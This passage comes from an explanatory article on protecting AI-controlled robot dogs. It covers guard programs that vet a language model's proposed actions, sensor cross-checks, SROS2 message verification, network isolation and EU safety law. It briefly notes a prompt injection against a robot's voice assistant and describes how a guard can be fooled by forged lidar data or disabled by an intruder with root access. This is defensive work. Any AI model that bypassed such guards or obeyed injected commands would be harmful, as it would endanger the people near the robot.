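A guard working from false data can approve a dangerous action. Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard would fail if its map were seriously wrong. Chepuri and Srivastava note that their program might approve an action meant for Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103. Forged lidar readings like those in Dorzhiev's experiment would mislead any guard that relied on them.

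A second sensor would help most if its readings reached the guard by a different route from the lidar's. With a distance sensor wired directly to it, the guard could stop the robot even if an intruder had forged the lidar messages. The guard could also compare the distance the legs have walked with the change in the robot's reported position. Neither method would be perfect, since cheap sensors have blind spots and feet slip.

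Stopping whenever two sensors disagree is usually the safest response, but it gives attackers an easy way to halt the robot. The owner of a patrol dog would therefore need an alert when this happens.

### Keeping intruders away from the guard

A guard can't protect the robot if another program can bypass it and send commands straight to the legs. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest placing their guard between the model and the robot's controls in ROS 2, and using SROS2, the security tools for ROS 2, to verify which program sent each message. The owner can then let the model's program propose actions but let only the guard issue motion commands. If the guard crashes, the robot must stop rather than accept unchecked commands from the model.

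When a robot can't verify who sent a message, or its owner hasn't switched the checks on, the next best protection is a separate network for the robot and its control computer. This is especially useful for a Go2 EDU, which may accept commands from any device on the same network. If the model runs in the cloud, a firewall can limit the robot's outside connections to that service.

The AI feature should also run without root access, which would limit the damage from a prompt injection like the one against the G1's voice assistant.

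Ideally, the guard runs on its own small computer, because an intruder with root access to the robot's main computer could switch off any guard running there.

Protections for the robot's communications are more mature than defences against misleading pictures. On a nine-point scale of technological readiness, Sabouri rates most perception defences at 3 to 5 and communication protections at 7 to 9, a range that means organisations already use them in the field. An owner with little time should therefore secure the network first.

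### What the law requires of makers

Two European Union laws will make some of these protections compulsory for robots sold there. The Machinery Regulation, adopted in 2023, applies from 20 January 2027. It requires most machines to have an emergency stop. Where the risks justify it, control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to create a hazard.

The Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers products with digital parts. From 11 September 2026, makers must report flaws that attackers are actively exploiting. From 11 December 2027, new products must also have secure default settings, and makers must provide security updates.

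A robot dog that loses power can fall on someone, so legged robots fit poorly into older safety standards, which often treat a machine without power as safe. In 2025, the International Organization for Standardization began work on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial mobile robots that have to balance actively. The standard is particularly relevant to emergency stops.
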